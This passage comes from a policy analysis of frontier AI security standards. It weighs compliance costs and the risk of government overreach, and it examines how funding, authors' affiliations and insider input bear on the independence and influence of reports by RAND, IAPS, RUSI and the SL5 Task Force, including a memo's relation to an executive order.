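**Smaller developers** would have to spend a larger share of their revenue on security. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100. At an assumed $300,000 a person, the team would cost $30 million a year, which is 0.15 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 60 per cent for one with $50 million. SAFE-AI has tiers to prevent this, but the lowest has no minimum size. Read literally, it would require a university group with a tiny model to register it and meet a baseline that Mitch and colleagues liken to SL3. California avoids the problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, but a dangerous model from a small developer would be just as harmful if stolen.

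Research could slow down if companies had to wait for inspections, or for clearances from an agency that already has a backlog. A company that spends heavily on security now may fall behind one that does not, and a common rule would at least treat American competitors alike. It would not apply to Chinese companies, so the United States would lose some of its lead. Supporters reply that theft would reduce that lead more. Nobody has measured either loss, which is another reason to run the pilot that IAPS proposes before making the strictest controls compulsory.

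Even voluntary schemes risk concentrating power. Large companies have the staff to help write standards, and they may prefer standards that they already meet. When the government chooses trusted partners, it gives those firms a head start with the strongest models. Published criteria and seats for smaller developers on any body that writes the rules would reduce favouritism.

Some people who would accept the cost still worry about **state control**. A government that can halt training for security reasons could also use that power to punish a company for its politics or to get early access to its models. Anthropic switched off two models after a single Commerce Department order in June 2026. *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that overreacting to models like Mythos could do much more damage than underreacting. It also criticises the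 White House for having underrated advanced AI.

Relying on voluntary agreements does not remove this danger. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that future AI risks will be harder to handle case by case. Without a law already in place, officials in a crisis might use whatever emergency powers they had, leaving companies little time to object. A law passed in advance could limit those powers by requiring published reasons, a deadline for each suspension and a right to appeal in court. It could also bar agencies from using what their testers find inside a company for any purpose except security. Mitch and colleagues suggest that, before any government hacker enters a company's network, the government and the company agree on the scope of the tests and how to share the findings.

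## Independence and influence

Officials seldom have time to redo a think tank's research, so they judge it partly by who paid for it, who wrote it and who supplied the facts. They also hear claims that a study has already changed policy, often from the organisation that published it. Readers can usually find the details they need to assess a study's independence and influence in its front matter, in funders' records and in the dates of official documents.

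### Who paid

RAND says that gifts from its supporters paid for its 2024 report on model weights. It began its August 2026 study of SL3 on its own initiative and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants. No client commissioned the SL3 study, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but RAND doesn't name the donors for either publication. A reader who wants to know whether they included an AI company's founders or investors has to ask RAND.

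IAPS has a stricter rule, accepting nothing from for-profit organisations and relying solely on non-profit philanthropic bodies and individuals. Its statement does not name these funders either, but Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, lists a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy (2024) lists another of $828,049, and the two total about $3.7 million.

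Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helped to start the SL5 Task Force, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The institute, the non-profit that hosted the task force, names 27 donors for 2025, including AWS, Meta and Microsoft, and thanks others who stayed anonymous. Some of the host's funding therefore came from companies that might one day have to meet SL5. The list gives no amounts and does not match donors to projects, so it does not show that company money reached the task force.

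Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, discloses much more. It gives the donor, date and amount for every gift of $70,000 or more. Five of these gifts, all from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, total about $34.6 million.

One philanthropic funder therefore supports IAPS, the SL5 draft and one of the main sources of data on AI progress. This is a reason for caution even if the funder never comments on a draft. Open Philanthropy files its IAPS grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so it is looking for people who already take those risks seriously. An institute might find it harder to renew its grant if it concluded that companies were spending too much on security. The funder's choice of grantees can affect which questions people study without changing any particular answer.

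The defence of philanthropic funding is that the funder has no model to sell and no security costs to cover. If IAPS gave up this money, it would probably have to turn to companies or government agencies, which have a more direct interest in the results. This defence seems right but incomplete. Readers can reasonably treat bodies with the same funder as a single source on whether AI security deserves priority, and as separate sources on any claim whose working they can check.

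RUSI's case is simpler because Google, which supported the taskforce on outside testing, has an obvious interest in the subject. Hurel and colleagues made developers responsible for all the technical safeguards and warned against letting security impede important tests, though a developer might have liked a paper that gave it good reasons to refuse testers access. Conclusions that go against a sponsor's interests are among the better signs of independence. However, the paper covers access by private evaluators and excludes regulators and the police, whose access a company might find less welcome. Nothing suggests that Google asked for this limit.

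### Who did the work

A footnote in RAND's 2024 report lists one author, Dan Lahav, as affiliated with Pattern Labs, but doesn't explain what the company does. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, sells security testing to AI developers. On its website, the company describes its chief executive as a co-author of the report. Such a firm gains when companies believe that attacks are likely and that they need outside testers. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes break-in tests by an outside firm.

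Those tests are ordinary good practice, and any competent panel would probably have recommended them. The feasibility scores are a bigger concern, because a small difference in judgement can change the security level at which a defence is introduced. If one researcher gives a lone professional a 15 per cent chance of succeeding with some attack and another gives 25 per cent, RAND's 20 per cent cut-off would bring in the defence at SL2 under the second estimate but not until at least SL3 under the first. Nobody has shown that Lahav's position affected any score, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can't recalculate the scores.

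A conflict of interest matters much less when readers can check the calculations themselves, such as how long it takes to move a 2-terabyte file out over a given connection. Given Irregular's involvement, it makes sense to rely on arguments of that kind as before and to look for a second opinion on the scores.

Several publications on frontier AI security involve some of the same people and organisations. *AI Security Priorities* had three authors employed by Irregular. Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo (not RAND's Sella Nevo), appears in the acknowledgements of both the SL5 draft and the RUSI paper, and the RUSI paper lists Irregular among the leading evaluators. RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 draft both acknowledge Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. Because of this overlap, agreement among all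 four publications amounts to fewer than four independent opinions.

Authors can also acquire an interest after they publish. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the SL5 draft, now runs an "AI Security Tech Lab she founded", which is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to her profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Her lab will matter more if companies adopt SL5, so she has an interest in its adoption. Building the mock sites may also make later versions of the standard more practical and give her a better idea of what it costs to meet. Readers should know about the lab, but it is not a reason to dismiss the standard.

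### What insiders add and what they may soften

Researchers without inside contacts tend to recommend things that companies already do or cannot do. RAND interviewed people who knew things it could not have learned from reading. They included eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, who knew which defences were in use, and government specialists who knew about attacks that never became public.

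A drawback of relying on industry experts is that the people who supply the facts are also affected by the conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an executive track in which decision-makers from AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators identify obstacles to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that these leaders provided steering input and worked in a way that was "sensitive to competitive pressures". When a company's head of security calls a control impossible, that may be the most useful fact the researchers receive or an attempt to protect a budget, and outsiders cannot tell which.

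Companies do not appear to have watered down the SL5 draft. It includes a 100-decibel reduction in radio leaks from their racks, which few would volunteer to make. If access did soften the draft, it most likely did so where the draft leaves the decision to the company, such as the limit on outgoing data or the certification of facilities by the company's own staff. Both have innocent explanations, since nobody has settled the right limit and no government agency certifies private AI sites.

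Another example is the time a company may take to switch SL5 on. *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff biography from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the goal as one to three months, while the draft standard allows six. Engineers may have explained that three months was unrealistic, companies may have wanted more time, or someone may have worded the goal loosely. Publishing the reason for such a change would take very little effort.

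Access to intelligence officials and security vendors can also bias conclusions in the other direction, because they spend their careers on attacks and may overrate the threat. A panel that mixes them with company staff is better than a panel of either group alone, provided the report says who held which view, and RAND's does not.

Readers can easily mistake acknowledgements for support. RAND, RUSI and the SL5 Task Force all list contributors, and RAND and the task force warn that those listed do not necessarily agree with the contents. The lists show who had a chance to correct mistakes. In RUSI's case, taskforce participants also reviewed drafts of the paper they had helped to shape, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outside reviewer's would be.

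### What counts as evidence of influence

The best evidence that a study changed something is a later text that cites it or copies a distinctive detail from it. The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, does both. It credits RAND's 2024 report for the term "SL5" and describes the attacker using RAND's figures for OC5. The assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times reported also used RAND's scale. These cases show that RAND influenced how people describe security. Showing that it influenced security itself would require a company's decision to install a defence and a record of its reasons.

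Organisations' own claims about their influence are weaker evidence. In its annual report, the Institute for Security and Technology says that its SL5 work has "already informed policy engagement". Its example is its own reply to a government request for information. The institute used its own research in the reply, which would count as influence only if officials changed something because of it. The institute also says that its work inspired a tracker that Anthropic launched on its transparency website. That claim is better because Anthropic could confirm or deny it.

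The timing of a recommendation is weak evidence of influence. Think tanks write about whatever governments are considering, so a recommendation will often appear shortly before a decision on the same subject, whether or not anyone in government read it.

### The IAPS memo and the executive order

Rosen and Covino published their memo, *After Mythos*, on 14 May 2026, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 nineteen days later. That day, Rosen and O'Brien wrote that the order "advances several recommendations" from the memo, so Rosen was making a claim about her own work.

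The White House was already weighing executive actions before Rosen and Covino's memo appeared, as the memo's first sentence acknowledges. The New York Times reported on 4 May that officials were discussing an order, according to Arab News' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported the next day that officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the previous week.

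The memo also had little time to change the text. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Politico published a draft the next day. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to that draft. If the published memo affected the wording, it probably did so within about a week.

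The contents overlap more in subject than in detail.

| Subject | What the memo recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | The intelligence director's office combines AI risk information for defenders | The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Testing models | CAISI tests internal models and covers more kinds of risk | The NSA decides which models pass a threshold for hacking skills |
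| Automated defence | CISA and the NSA try out AI for break-in tests on federal networks | CISA expands programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools |
| Experts | A reserve corps with security clearances | More hiring through an existing federal programme |
| Protecting weights | Standards, a pilot site and NSA help | No specific measure |

On most of these subjects, the government chose a different agency or method from the one IAPS recommended, and it left out the memo's first recommendation. BGR identifies two notable changes between the May draft and the signed order. One added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies consult. This is mildly in the memo's favour, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, though the order never mentions CAISI. The other shortened the government's early access to models. After the signing, an IAPS researcher argued that longer periods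 allow better testing.

The shared subjects are only weak evidence that the memo influenced the order, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it did. The reader would expect this much overlap 90 per cent of the time if the memo had influence, but it might still appear 60 per cent of the time without it, because everyone in Washington was discussing the same model. Seeing the overlap should then raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent. The evidence would be stronger if the order had made the intelligence director's office the hub, as the memo proposed. If that had a 30 per cent chance of happening with the memo's influence and 2 per cent without it, the estimate would rise from 10 per cent to about 63 per cent.

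Some explanations for the order don't involve the memo. Leicht and Phillips-Robins attribute the government's interest to warnings from companies that had tried Mythos, and the milder result to pushback from figures aligned with Silicon Valley. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration between those concerned about national security and those opposed to regulation.

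The order cites no think tank, but this proves little because presidential orders rarely cite sources. IAPS gives unpublished briefings, and Rosen used to work at the National Security Council, so the institute could have made its case in private before 14 May. Dated drafts of the order from before and after such a briefing, or an official's account of it, would be good evidence of influence. The public record shows that IAPS and the White House agreed on several subjects at about the same time, but not that one caused the other. The separate presidential memo on securing data centres is closer to IAPS's first recommendation, so its drafting history would be a better place to look for influence.

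### Questions to put to a report

These five questions work for a long study or a two-page memo. *After Mythos* supplies most of the examples.

1. What does it cover? Rosen and Covino say what federal agencies should do. They do not assess any particular company, so nobody should quote the memo as a finding about OpenAI or Google.
2. Who was asked? The memo names nobody its authors consulted. RAND's 2024 report names some of its experts and counts the rest by type of job, which at least shows who was missing.
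3. What can be checked? The memo says that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. The Financial Times report in December seems to confirm this, but the critic who spoke on the record was Rosen, so her statement and the memo are one opinion. The newspaper's two unnamed sources may be independent of her, and a reader would want to know what they had seen.
4. Who paid, and would they have minded the opposite conclusion? If the funders are anonymous, the second half has no answer, and readers should lean more heavily on the parts they can check.
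5. What would show it wrong? The memo's urgency rests partly on its estimate of China's lag, which new Chinese models will support or undermine. RAND's SL3 list would fail if testers with a criminal gang's resources repeatedly reached the weights of a company that had installed all 262 controls. If the authors of a report cannot name any such result, readers should treat its conclusions as opinion.
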